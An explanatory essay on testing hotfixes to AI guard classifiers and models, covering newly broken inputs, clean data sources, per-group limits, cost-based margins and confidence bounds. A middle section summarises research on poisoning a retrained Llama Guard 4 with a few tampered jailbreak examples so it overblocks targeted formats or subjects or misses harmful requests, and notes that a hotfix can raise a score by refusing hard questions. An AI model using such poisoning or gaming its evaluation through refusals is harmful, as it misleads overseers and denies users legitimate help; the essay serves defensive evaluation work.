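Sheng and Lu studied six updates to openly available models, five of them between successive models of similar ability. Their results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 show that the average provides little information.

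| Test | Change in accuracy | Share of old correct answers newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| MATH, harder mathematics | +7.5 points | 5.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | +1.2 points | 12.0% |
| MBPP, programming | +2.8 points | 13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| GPQA, hard science questions | +4.5 points | 41.5% |

The GPQA figure probably includes many lucky guesses by the old model, since these models score close to chance on that test. These were also new releases with seven to nine billion parameters, and a hotfix should change much less. But average accuracy improved in every row, so a gate that checked only for a drop would have passed this update on all six tests.

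When the hotfix is a retrained guard classifier, a newly broken input is a harmless request that the old system answered correctly and the new one blocks. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a model that answers questions about images and learns to abstain when it can't answer. It sets the abstention threshold by measuring how many originally correct answers would be lost on images kept out of training. An operator could set a guard's threshold the same way.

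A hotfix can also break defences that worked before. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found that image classifiers with better average accuracy and resistance to attack were still fooled by some attacks that their predecessors had resisted. The incident set contains only attacks that beat the baseline, and the clean set contains no attacks, so the operator also needs a set of attacks that the baseline stopped. Angioni and colleagues search for a new attack on each model separately, because an attack designed for the old model may miss the new one's weak point.

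### Separating real changes from noise

If a language model chooses its words partly at random, an answer can change from right to wrong without any change to the model. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured how much this matters by giving 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two pairs of models, ten times each. A question counts as reliably changed if

|new share correct − old share correct| > 1.96 × standard error of the difference.

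For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the cutoff was about 0.17. A question that went from nine right answers out of ten to eight therefore counted as unchanged, but a drop to seven counted as worse.

Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3. It reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%. The losses were concentrated in physics, where about two questions improved for every three that got worse. Qwen3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen2.5 but did worse in law. Someone using Llama for physics or Qwen for law would have been worse off after the update, even though the overall score rose.

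Cacioli also compared the two Llama models using a single run with the randomness turned off. That run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them hadn't changed reliably over the repeated runs, and it missed 179 of the 425 that had. Asking each question three times would have given fairly stable results, which is feasible for most clean sets. Even with repeated runs, the 254 apparent losses in the Qwen comparison may be due to chance, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce more.

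The code that runs the tests can also distort the comparison. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a video model on 506 pairs of clips, running each pair under four settings. Correcting a scoring bug moved accuracy by 0.2 points but changed the outcome of 11 tests. A later revision raised accuracy from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the number of correct tests fell from 228 to 226, because accuracy counted only tests with a clear result, which fell from 470 to 442.

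The same thing can happen when an operator tests a language model. If the test code counts only the questions the model answered, a hotfix can raise its score by refusing the hard ones. The operator should count a refusal on a harmless task as a wrong answer, and should test the baseline and the hotfix with the same version of the test code.

Labelling usually takes the most work. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where running a new model on a patient's record takes little effort, but a doctor needs 10 to 15 minutes to check the prediction. Its method ranks inputs by signs of a new mistake, such as how far the model's prediction has moved since the update, so that reviewers see the most likely mistakes first. For each of the 80 combinations of classifier and update type, it found new mistakes earlier on average than the competing methods did, but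 the tests used only tabular data.

When a filter either allows or blocks each input, only the inputs on which the old and new versions disagree need labels. If the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the input can't be newly broken or repaired. The image-sharing site's engineers could run both versions on 10,000 unlabelled uploads and label the 200 disagreements. This would find all 120 newly broken images and all 80 repaired ones, which gives the exact change in accuracy on those uploads.

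### Three sources of clean data

An operator can draw the clean set for a language model from real traffic, standard task benchmarks, or harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each source misses some problems that another can reveal.

| Source | What it measures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | How often ordinary users will meet a wrong refusal | Rare kinds of request |
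| Task benchmarks | Lost abilities, such as mathematics | Wrong refusals of sensitive but harmless requests |
| Harmless lookalikes | Overblocking close to the decision boundary | How often such requests occur in practice |

Production traffic is the only one of the three that directly estimates what users will experience. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that adding its guards to a Claude model raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on the 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's traffic, or about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the next generation of the system, or one request in 2,000. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the first is an increase over an unguarded model and the second is a rate.

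Both figures are also averages over all subjects. Nineteen extra refusals spread evenly over 5,000 conversations would bother hardly anyone, but the same 19 could be every conversation about some specialised branch of biology. Some refusals in real traffic are correct, because some users do ask for harmful things, so someone has to read the blocked requests to find out which were harmless. Traffic recorded under the old guard may also contain too few of the requests it used to block, if users learned to stop sending them.

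Task benchmarks have known correct answers, so they are the easiest way to detect the kind of damage seen in gpt-oss-20b's mathematics performance. But few school mathematics problems mention weapons or hacking, so a guard that blocks every question about computer security could leave a mathematics score unchanged.

Refusal benchmarks fill that gap. XSTest (2024) contains 250 harmless prompts that a careless filter might block, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench (2024) contains 80,000 prompts written by language models, including a harder subset of about 1,000. More recent work on defences still uses sets of this kind. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts a model's internal computation while the model writes, measures wrong refusals on XSTest and a similar set called OKTest, and measures general helpfulness separately on AlpacaEval.

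Dang and colleagues also plotted Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations of different prompts, and some jailbreaks overlapped with the harmless XSTest prompts. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three, so the model may still distinguish the two. But the overlap suggests that a fix for such jailbreaks could also block some of the harmless prompts.

Refusal benchmarks contain only difficult cases, so they don't estimate how often a guard wrongly refuses requests in real use. A guard that blocks 10% of XSTest might block almost none of a day's traffic. The benchmarks are also public, so a developer may have trained on them, and they are too general for many incidents. After the Fable 5 incident, for example, the important harmless requests were about coding and debugging. An operator then needs new harmless lookalikes written for the incident, as in *PatchBench*, and can collect some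 of them from requests that the candidate blocks and the baseline allows.

### Tampered incident examples

Attackers can also cause damage that an ordinary clean set is unlikely to reveal. An operator that retrains its guard on recorded attacks trains it on text that attackers wrote. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) tested what happens when some of those attackers want to make the guard worse.

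They retrained Llama Guard 4, a guard classifier from Meta, on 6,000 samples. Half were harmless conversations, and the other half were jailbreaks that a language model had generated from recorded examples, as in Peng and colleagues' rapid-response method. The attackers could alter only a few of the recorded examples, but altering eighteen was enough to influence up to 1% of the training samples.

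The researchers then gave the guard harmless exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in five formats, including JSON, HTML and YAML, which are structured text formats that programs commonly use. Without tampering, the guard blocked almost none of the questions in any format.

| Format the attackers targeted | Blocked in that format | Highest rate in any other format |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 2.0% |
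| Multiple choice | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 0.3% |

Attackers could also target a specific subject. In tests on five subjects, the guard blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions in the targeted subject and 4.7% in the others. The rate for the targeted subject ranged from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law. In another test, the guard blocked all the harmless coding requests and none of the general chats.

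An operator who tested that last guard only on general chats would have seen no damage. A mixed clean set might also miss it. If 1% of the requests in the set were in JSON, blocking all of them would raise the overall false refusal rate by only one percentage point, so the guard would pass a test that allowed a one-point increase.

Huang and colleagues also showed that tampering could make the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests when attackers included a particular theme.

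These experiments used one main guard classifier, and the attackers knew a lot about how the operator generated its training data. A company with other safeguards might be harder to attack. But the number of altered examples was small, and a new incident may provide few examples. Sangfor needs only 30 examples to start a round of retraining.

### Limits for each group

To catch this kind of damage, the gate needs limits for each important group as well as for the average. The clean accuracy condition applies to each group separately, with its own margin, and the limit on the false refusal rate also applies to each group. The medical scans in the upload example would fail this test even with a margin of 30 points.

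Choosing the groups in advance is difficult. Subject and language are obvious choices, and Huang and colleagues' results are a good reason to add format. The same exam question can pass as multiple choice and fail as JSON, so running a benchmark only in its usual format isn't enough. The operator should also include groups that resemble the incident, where a fix is most likely to overblock, and any small group for which a wrong refusal would be especially harmful.

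Random samples contain few inputs from rare groups, so the operator has to collect extra ones. It should then weight each group by its real share of traffic when computing the overall average. Otherwise, if medical scans were 1% of traffic but 20% of the clean set, they would have 20 times their real influence on the average. Estimates for small groups are also uncertain, which affects how many examples the gate needs.

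No list of groups will cover everything, so reviewers should also look at what the newly broken inputs have in common. If most of them mention the same company or share a format, the reviewers may have found a group nobody thought to test.

The other safeguard is to check where the incident examples came from before training on them. Confirming that each example is a real attack isn't enough, because Huang and colleagues required their altered examples to remain harmful requests, so they would pass that check. An operator can record which account sent each example and when, and limit how many training samples come from any one source. If a source looks suspicious, engineers can retrain without it and see whether the wrong refusals disappear.

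Automatic screening helps, but it doesn't replace the tests on each group. When Huang and colleagues had a language model inspect the examples before training, it missed 10.3% of the altered ones overall and 24.1% of those aimed at coding requests, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones.

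## How should the thresholds be chosen?

An operator has to choose two numbers for the basic gate, the floor on incident accuracy and the margin on clean accuracy. Both choices depend on which harms the operator is more willing to accept. A strict margin protects ordinary users from a fix that makes the model less accurate for them. But whenever a fix fails the gate, the baseline keeps running and the attacks keep succeeding, so a margin of zero is not necessarily the cautious choice.

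### The largest acceptable fall

Let *a* be the share of all inputs that are attacks, and *s* the share of those attacks that the hotfix stops and the baseline let through. *H* is the harm one successful attack does, and *c* is the cost of one error on an ordinary input. If clean accuracy falls by *m*, the hotfix prevents an average harm of *a* × *s* × *H* per input and adds an average cost of (1 − *a*) × *m* × *c*. Releasing it beats keeping the baseline as long as the harm prevented is larger than the cost added, so the largest acceptable fall is

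*m*_max = (*a* × *s* × *H*) / ((1 − *a*) × *c*).

The image-sharing site receives a million uploads a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its hotfix lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which adds about 4,000 errors a day. If it does as well on live attacks as on the incident set, it stops 95 of the 100. That is about 42 added errors for each attack stopped, so the hotfix is worth deploying only if one attack does more harm than about 42 ordinary errors.

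The site only needs to estimate the ratio of *H* to *c*, and often only whether it is above or below 42. If the attack images are adverts that moderators delete within the hour, letting one through may well do less harm than rejecting 42 people's photographs. If they are intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent, most people would put the ratio much higher. At a ratio of 100, the largest acceptable fall is about 0.95 points.

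That figure is an upper limit on accuracy loss. A hotfix that loses less is better than the baseline, but another candidate might stop the same attacks and lose only 0.1 points.

The calculation also treats all ordinary errors alike. The 0.4-point fall combines 120 images that the hotfix newly gets wrong with 80 that it newly gets right, out of 10,000 in the clean set. People may mind a new error more than they value a correction they never asked for. If the site counts each new error as two and each correction as one error saved, the net increase per 10,000 uploads rises from 40 errors to 160. The hotfix is then worthwhile only if one attack does at least as much harm as about 168 ordinary errors. If the site judges an attack to be only 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, it should keep looking for a better fix.

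The formula is not useful for setting a margin when attacks do extreme harm. If one attack does as much harm as about 10,000 ordinary errors, blocking every upload would do less harm than running the baseline. The operator can then take the system offline, as Anthropic and xAI did, and compare the candidates with each other.

### Publicity and changes of technique

The attack share can change quickly after an incident. Many more people may learn the technique from news coverage, and a patch gives the original attackers a reason to try something else. The table holds the site's traffic constant at a million uploads a day and the drop in clean accuracy at 0.4 points.

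| Situation | Attacks per day | Attacks stopped | Added errors per attack stopped | Largest acceptable fall at a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 100 | 95 | 42 | 0.95 points |
| Publicity brings ten times as many attacks | 1,000 | 950 | 4.2 | 9.5 points |
| Attackers change technique, and the hotfix stops only 20% | 100 | 20 | 200 | 0.2 points |
| Both happen | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 2 points |

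The same hotfix is well worth releasing in the second row but not in the third. An operator that expects attackers to adapt should therefore use the share of new variants that the fix stops, which is usually lower than incident accuracy.

The attack share in the formula is the share the operator would expect if the baseline were still running. After a successful fix, many attackers may give up, leaving few attacks in the logs. Calculating the share from those logs would make a successful fix look pointless.

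Sometimes attackers lose interest for other reasons. Suppose they drop the technique after ten days, when the hotfix has stopped 950 attacks. At a ratio of 100, stopping those attacks is worth 95,000 ordinary errors. The hotfix keeps adding 4,000 errors a day, so by about day 24 its errors outweigh the attacks it stopped. An operator can therefore accept a larger fall in ordinary accuracy from a fix it will replace within days than from one it will leave in place.

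### The floor on incident accuracy

Turning the formula round gives the smallest share of attacks that a fix must stop to be worth its cost:

*s*_min = ((1 − *a*) × *m* × *c*) / (*a* × *H*).

If ordinary accuracy falls by 0.4 points and the ratio is 100, then by this calculation alone the site could release a hotfix that stopped only 40% of the attacks it was built to stop.

Most operators would want a higher floor than that, partly because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. This matters little for spam, since the harm grows with the number of images that get through. For a jailbreak that draws out dangerous instructions, the first success may do nearly all the harm. Peng and colleagues similarly expect quick fixes to work better when each failure does little damage, or when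 an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to cause harm, because the operator then has time to patch the system.

A candidate that stops only 40% of the recorded attacks will also probably do worse on altered ones.

### Absolute and relative limits

The basic gate has an absolute floor for incident accuracy and a relative margin for clean accuracy. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes software that lets a team write both kinds of condition and checks each new version of a model against them. A condition can use three quantities: the new model's accuracy (*n*), the old model's accuracy (*o*), and the share of inputs on which their predictions differ (*d*).

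Users of ease.ml/ci included an absolute condition, *n* > constant, to catch versions with unacceptably low quality or obvious bugs, but it is a poor substitute for a margin. With an absolute limit of 93%, the upload filter's hotfix passes at 93.6%, but so would a fix that lowered another system's accuracy from 99% to 93.1%. If the clean set were harder and the baseline scored 92%, a fix that left every answer unchanged would fail.

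A relative condition has the form *n* − *o* > constant. Renggli and colleagues describe users who set a small positive constant, so that each version had to be better than the last, because they couldn't let quality drop in a product people were using. A hotfix is meant to stop attacks, and requiring it to improve clean accuracy would rule out most useful fixes. The operator can set a negative constant instead, such as −0.4 points.

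The third quantity, *d*, limits the share of predictions a new version may change. An operator can measure this share without labels. For the upload filter's hotfix, it was 2%. The limit has to be tight because a new version can introduce many errors even when its overall accuracy rises. For example, if a new version of the filter changes 10% of its predictions and gains two points of accuracy, it has corrected its predictions on 6% of the inputs and introduced errors on 4%.

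### Several hotfixes in a row

A margin measured against the version then running allows small losses to add up over successive hotfixes. Suppose the site allows each hotfix to lose half a point of clean accuracy, and each one does. The first takes accuracy from 94.0% to 93.5%, the second to 93.0%, and the tenth to 89.0%. All ten pass, but together they add 50,000 errors a day. Losses don't have to build up like this, as Sangfor's six rounds showed, but a gate that compares each hotfix only with the previous version can't detect it when they do.

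The remedy is to also compare each hotfix with a fixed reference, such as the last fully tested planned release. The site could allow accuracy to fall by up to 0.5 points from the running version and up to 1.0 point from the reference. If two hotfixes had each lowered accuracy by half a point, a third that did the same would fail, and the engineers would have to recover some accuracy before releasing it.

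The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar guidance for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers can get the FDA's authorisation in advance for a plan of future changes. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. It also recommends that manufacturers describe the cumulative effect of all the changes and how one change affects another.

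For a hotfix, the operator needs to keep the reference model runnable and rerun it whenever the clean set changes, because a score of 94.0% on last year's uploads can't serve as a reference for this year's. The cost formula also applies to the total: the combined drop in accuracy since the reference has to be worth the attacks that all the fixes together still stop. If nobody has used one of the attacks for months, its fix may now be lowering accuracy without stopping anything. Removing that fix is easy if it was a filter rule and hard if the engineers trained it into the weights.

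### One margin or several

The operator can also use the cost formula to set the separate margins that protect small groups such as medical scans, applying it to each group with that group's own cost per error. The total cost then stays within the harm prevented, because no group can exceed its share of the allowance.

Suppose wrongly blocking a scan does as much harm as 20 ordinary errors. At a ratio of 100, the margin for scans is 0.95 divided by 20, or about 0.05 points. That allows roughly five extra errors a day among the site's 10,000 scans. The margin for the other uploads stays at 0.95 points. The site would need far more than the 100 scans in its clean set to detect a 0.05-point drop in scan accuracy, so it may have to collect more scans or accept a looser margin.

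### Hard conditions or a weighted score

An operator could combine everything into one score, instead of setting separate conditions, and release the candidate that scores highest. The choice then depends on the weights, even if nobody has thought about them. Averaging incident accuracy and clean accuracy gives the site's hotfix (95.0 + 93.6) / 2 = 94.3. A candidate that stopped every attack but scored only 90.0% on the clean set would score 95.0 and be released instead. It would stop five more attacks a day but add 36,000 errors. A simple average gives equal weight to a point of incident accuracy, which here is one attack a day, and a point of clean accuracy, which is 10,000 errors.

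A weighted score can use real costs:

net benefit = attacks stopped × *H* − errors added × *c*.

At a ratio of 100, the hotfix scores 9,500 − 4,000 = 5,500 and the stricter candidate scores 10,000 − 40,000 = −30,000, where one unit equals one ordinary error.

Hard conditions, by contrast, ignore how narrowly a candidate passes or fails. A 95% floor on attacks stopped would reject a candidate that stopped 94.5% of them with no loss of clean accuracy, although its net benefit is 9,450. But hard conditions still protect users when the harm estimates are wrong. If the site had overestimated the harm of an attack tenfold, a weighted score could approve a fix that did far more damage than the attacks, while a fixed margin would limit that damage.

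It is sensible to exclude unacceptable candidates with hard conditions and then use the weighted score to choose among the rest. In ease.ml/ci, users can write weighted sums of the three quantities inside a condition, but a version has to meet every condition to pass. One of the most popular rules among the users Renggli and colleagues supported required the new model to be more accurate than the old one without changing too many predictions. The users wanted to avoid sudden changes in quality that customers would notice. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers how they will check that better sensitivity (the share of real cases a device detects) doesn't come with an unacceptable loss of specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves alone).

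### A better guard or a stricter one?

Each threshold a guard classifier could use is an operating point with its own detection rate (the share of attacks it catches) and false refusal rate. Retraining changes the harm scores, so a threshold of 0.80 may be much stricter for the new guard than for the old one. Comparing the two guards at the same threshold can therefore be misleading.

To compare a retrained guard fairly with the baseline, the operator adjusts its threshold until its false refusal rate on the clean set equals the baseline's, then measures its detection rate at that threshold. The invented figures below compare two retrained guards with a baseline on new attacks from the incident's attack families.

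| Guard | Threshold | False refusal rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as it was running | 0.80 | 1% | 10% |
| Baseline, lower threshold | 0.50 | 5% | 90% |
| Guard A, same threshold as before | 0.80 | 5% | 90% |
| Guard A, matched to the baseline | 0.93 | 1% | 10% |
| Guard B, same threshold as before | 0.80 | 3% | 97% |
| Guard B, matched to the baseline | 0.88 | 1% | 92% |

Guard A is no better than the old guard when both have the same false refusal rate. It seems to have raised detection from 10% to 90% at the old threshold, but the engineers could have got the same result by lowering the old guard's threshold. Guard B is better than the old guard at telling attacks from harmless requests, and it catches 92% of attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

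The operator still has to choose guard B's threshold, and should compare neighbouring thresholds with each other as well as with the baseline. Suppose guard B receives a million requests a day, including 100 attacks. Lowering its threshold from the matched value of 0.88 to 0.80 would catch five more attacks and block about 20,000 more harmless requests, or 4,000 for each extra attack. Compared with the baseline, guard B at 0.80 would catch 87 more attacks and block the same 20,000 extra harmless requests, or about 230 for each extra attack. Operators who think a missed attack is 300 times as bad as a blocked harmless request would therefore approve 0.80 if they looked only at the comparison with the baseline, even though they would do much better at 0.88.

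Peng and colleagues used this kind of matching for one of the five quick fixes they tested. After fine-tuning Llama-Guard-2, a guard model from Meta, they reset its threshold on the training data so that the system refused as many requests as before. Refusals still rose slightly on WildChat, a collection of queries people had sent to ChatGPT, but attack success fell sharply. They took this as evidence that the guard had become better at recognising jailbreaks, not merely stricter.

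They caution, however, that the harmless examples used for fine-tuning also came from WildChat, which the original guard had probably never seen, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what WildChat queries look like. An operator can reduce both problems by setting the threshold on clean inputs kept out of training and checking the false refusal rate on ordinary requests from another source.

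Matching the baseline's rate is a way to judge the patch. An operator may still choose to run a stricter guard, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Thresholds in published practice

Published figures are of limited help in choosing thresholds. Renggli and colleagues give examples in which a new model has to gain two points of accuracy or may change at most 10% of predictions, but these numbers are illustrations. Their list of conditions that users found useful leaves the constants blank for each team to fill in. They also report that five well-known image classifiers gave different results on up to 25% of ImageNet images, and argue that successive versions of one model should differ less. A 10% limit is therefore realistic for engineers to meet, but these results don't show how much change users can tolerate.

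*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point tolerance. The study tested simulated robots that carry out a task in four phases, with a separately trained controller for each. In the main experiment, two robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole. The researchers replaced one controller at a time, 48 times in all, and ran each combination 100 times. Their full test accepted a replacement if the success rate fell by less than five points.

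The researchers labelled 24 of the 48 replacements as regressions, and this tolerance accepted 12 of them. Of those 12, 11 had lowered the success rate and one had left it unchanged. A tolerance of two points would have accepted seven regressions, and a tolerance of ten points would have accepted 14.

Qin and colleagues explain that a tolerance is useful because a success rate from a limited number of runs varies by chance, and without a tolerance the decision could change each time someone repeated the test. But this reasoning would justify three points or eight as well as five, depending on the number of runs. On two other tasks, where the controllers never succeeded, the researchers measured reward instead and kept the number 5, while acknowledging that it didn't mean the same thing on that scale. Sangfor also allows a drop of five points, but in an F1 score, which is neither a success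 rate nor a reward. Neither source derives the number in a way that would apply to a hotfix.

The FDA doesn't supply a number either. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The retrained version should give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within "a pre-specified non-inferiority margin of z%" of the original device. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that still counts as no worse in practice. The FDA leaves *z* unspecified but says a completed plan should contain specific criteria whenever possible. It also asks which clinical considerations were used to set them, so the manufacturer has to connect the margin to what happens to patients.

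The guidance is more definite about what follows a failure. The manufacturer fixes the criteria before testing. If a change doesn't meet them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change, though it may retest if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Ballard Spahr (2025), a US law firm, explains that a change that can't meet the plan's criteria needs a new submission to the agency. The guidance isn't binding, but a hotfix team can follow the same practice by writing down its thresholds before it sees a candidate's scores. Otherwise, a team under pressure can find a reason to accept a 0.6-point fall.

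An operator considering a threshold from elsewhere can use the cost formula to check what it implies. A five-point margin would allow the upload filter about 50,000 extra errors a day in exchange for stopping 95 attacks. The site should accept that margin only if it believes that one attack does more harm than about 526 ordinary errors.

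## How many examples does the gate need?

A hotfix can pass or fail the gate by luck. A fix that stops 90% of attacks of a certain kind has a 12% chance of stopping all 20 attacks in an incident set. The operator wants to know how the fix would do on all attacks of that kind and on all ordinary inputs. Test scores only estimate this, and the quality of the estimate depends on how many examples the operator has and where they came from.

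### A lower bound on incident accuracy

Suppose a fix stops *k* of *n* recorded attacks. The operator can compute the lowest true accuracy, *L*, that is still reasonably compatible with this result. It is the value at which a score of *k* or better would happen only 5% of the time:

sum over *i* from *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *i*) × *L*^*i* × (1 − *L*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attacks out of *n*. Statisticians call *L* the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, lower bound at one-sided 95% confidence. When the fix stops every attack, the formula shrinks to *L*^*n* = 0.05.

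| Attacks stopped | Score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86.1% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95.0% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.7% |
| 196 of 200 | 98% | 95.5% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 2,995 of 2,995 | 100% | 99.9% |

The upload filter's hotfix stopped 190 of 200 attacks, or 95%, but that result only supports a claim that it stops at least about 92%. The site has to decide whether its 95% floor applies to the score or to this lower bound. If it applies to the bound, the hotfix needs to stop at least 196 of the 200. A fix that really stops 98% of attacks would reach 196 only about 63% of the time, so the site would reject more than a third of such fixes. To reject fewer, it could collect more attacks or lower the floor. To support a claim like Anthropic's, that a classifier blocks a technique in over 99% of cases, an operator needs at least 299 attempts with no failures.

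Many evaluations use a simpler formula, based on the normal distribution, in which the margin of error is a multiple of

√( score × (1 − score) / *n* ).

If a fix stops 20 of 20 attacks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the fix were certain to stop every attack. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the results themselves, also gave intervals that were too narrow. It can't help with a perfect score, because resampling 20 successes always gives 20 successes.

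Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects the normal formula, or a Bayesian interval. They find the exact bound a little too cautious. But for 20 out of 20, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely gives a lower bound of 86.7%. The choice between these methods therefore matters much less than avoiding the normal formula. With thousands of examples, as in most clean sets, the normal formula works well.

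None of these bounds applies directly to an F1 score like the one in Sangfor's gate, because F1 isn't a simple average over inputs. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues count the true and false positives and negatives, draw many sets of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced those counts, and compute F1 for each set.

### Attacks from the same family

The bounds above treat every attack as an independent trial. But the site's 200 attack images come from four families of 50, and images within a family share a technique. If the hotfix stops one image in a family, it will probably stop most of the others in that family.

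The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results within a family go together. At 0, one result gives no information about the rest of its family. At 1, a whole family succeeds or fails together. With *m* attacks in each family, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the number of independent attacks that would carry the same information. For the site, with *m* = 50 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 200 attacks are equivalent to about 8 independent ones. Even if the hotfix had stopped all 200, the lower bound would be roughly 69%, compared with 98.5% for 200 independent attacks.

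| Families | Attacks per family | ρ | Equivalent independent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0.04 | 68 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.74 | 5 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.5 | 67 |

Collecting ten times as many attacks from the same four families hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent attacks can never exceed the number of families divided by ρ. Having a language model write thousands of variants of one attack adds little for the same reason. Variants are useful if the operator only wants to claim that the fix stops that one technique, but a broader claim requires testing more techniques.

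The values 0.04 and 0.74 in the table come from tests of mathematics and programming, not from attacks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a ρ of about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, in which many questions are variants of one template, and about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Variants of one attack are probably closer to GSM-Symbolic.

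Qiu also showed that the standard deviation of a score on 100 mathematics questions was 2.7 points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual 95% intervals stayed the same width, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The operator can correct for this by multiplying the usual margin of error by the square root of the design effect. For the site's hotfix, that raises the standard error of incident accuracy from about 1.5 points to 7.8. But ρ is hard to estimate, because four families give very little information about how much families differ. Qiu therefore recommends taking it from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. An operator could use its records of how earlier hotfixes did on earlier attack families. Since ρ depends on the model as well as the test, an old estimate is only a guide.

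### Showing that the fall is small enough

Engineers often release a hotfix if accuracy on the clean set hasn't fallen significantly, meaning by more than chance would plausibly explain. The smaller the clean set, the easier this check is to pass. A set of 50 images would almost never show a significant fall, so nearly every hotfix would pass.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the fall in ordinary accuracy is at least as large as the margin. The operator approves the hotfix only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption. In practice, the operator computes an upper bound on the fall and checks that it is below the margin.

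Because both versions classify the same images, the calculation needs only the number of newly broken images *b*, the number of repaired images *c* and the size of the clean set *n*:

fall = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*

upper bound = fall + 1.645 × standard error.

The factor 1.645 gives one-sided 95% confidence. Here is the result for the site's clean set, next to a clean set a tenth of the size with the same proportions:

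| | 10,000 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Newly broken | 120 | 12 |
| Repaired | 80 | 8 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0.40 points | 0.40 points |
| Standard error | 0.14 points | 0.45 points |
| Upper bound on the fall | 0.63 points | 1.14 points |
| Is the fall significant? | Yes | No |
| Does it pass a one-point margin? | Yes | No |

With 10,000 images, the fall in accuracy is clearly real but clearly smaller than one point. With 1,000, the fall could easily be zero, but it could also be more than a point. A gate that tested for a statistically significant fall would have made the wrong decision both times, rejecting the hotfix with 10,000 images and approving it with 1,000.

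Comparing the versions on the same images also makes the test much more precise. If the site had tested the baseline on one set of 10,000 images and the hotfix on another, the upper bound would have been about 0.96 points. Lowering it to 0.63 points would have taken nearly six times as many images for each version.

When few results differ, "no detectable difference" is weak evidence that two systems are equally good. Qin and colleagues report "no detectable difference" between two ways of deciding whether to accept a new robot controller. Each method decided correctly in 75% of 48 cases, and each was right in four cases where the other was wrong. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, gave a p-value of 1.0. By the formula above, one method could still be roughly ten percentage points worse than the other.

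Renggli and colleagues' ease.ml/ci software computes a confidence interval for the quantity in each release condition, then marks the condition true, false or unknown. The result is unknown when only part of the interval meets the condition, as with the 1,000-image test. Users choose in advance whether an unknown result counts as a pass or a fail. For a hotfix, counting it as a fail protects ordinary users but keeps the baseline running, so the best response is often to test more inputs.

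The operator can plan for this by estimating the size of the test before running it. If the versions disagree on a share *d* of inputs, the number of inputs that gives a sound fix about an 80% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = 6.2 × *d* / (margin − expected fall)².

For the site, *d* is 2% and the expected fall is 0.4 points. A one-point margin needs about 3,400 images, and a half-point margin needs about 124,000. Only the disagreements need labels, which is about 70 images for the one-point margin and 2,500 for the half-point margin.

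Small groups with strict margins are harder to test. To show that accuracy on medical scans has fallen by less than the 0.05-point margin for that group, the site would need about 6,000 scans with none newly broken. Adding groups also makes it harder for good fixes to pass. If a good fix has a 90% chance of passing each of ten group tests and the results are independent, it has a 35% chance of passing them all. The operator therefore needs enough examples in each group to make a good fix very likely to pass.

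### Answers that change from run to run

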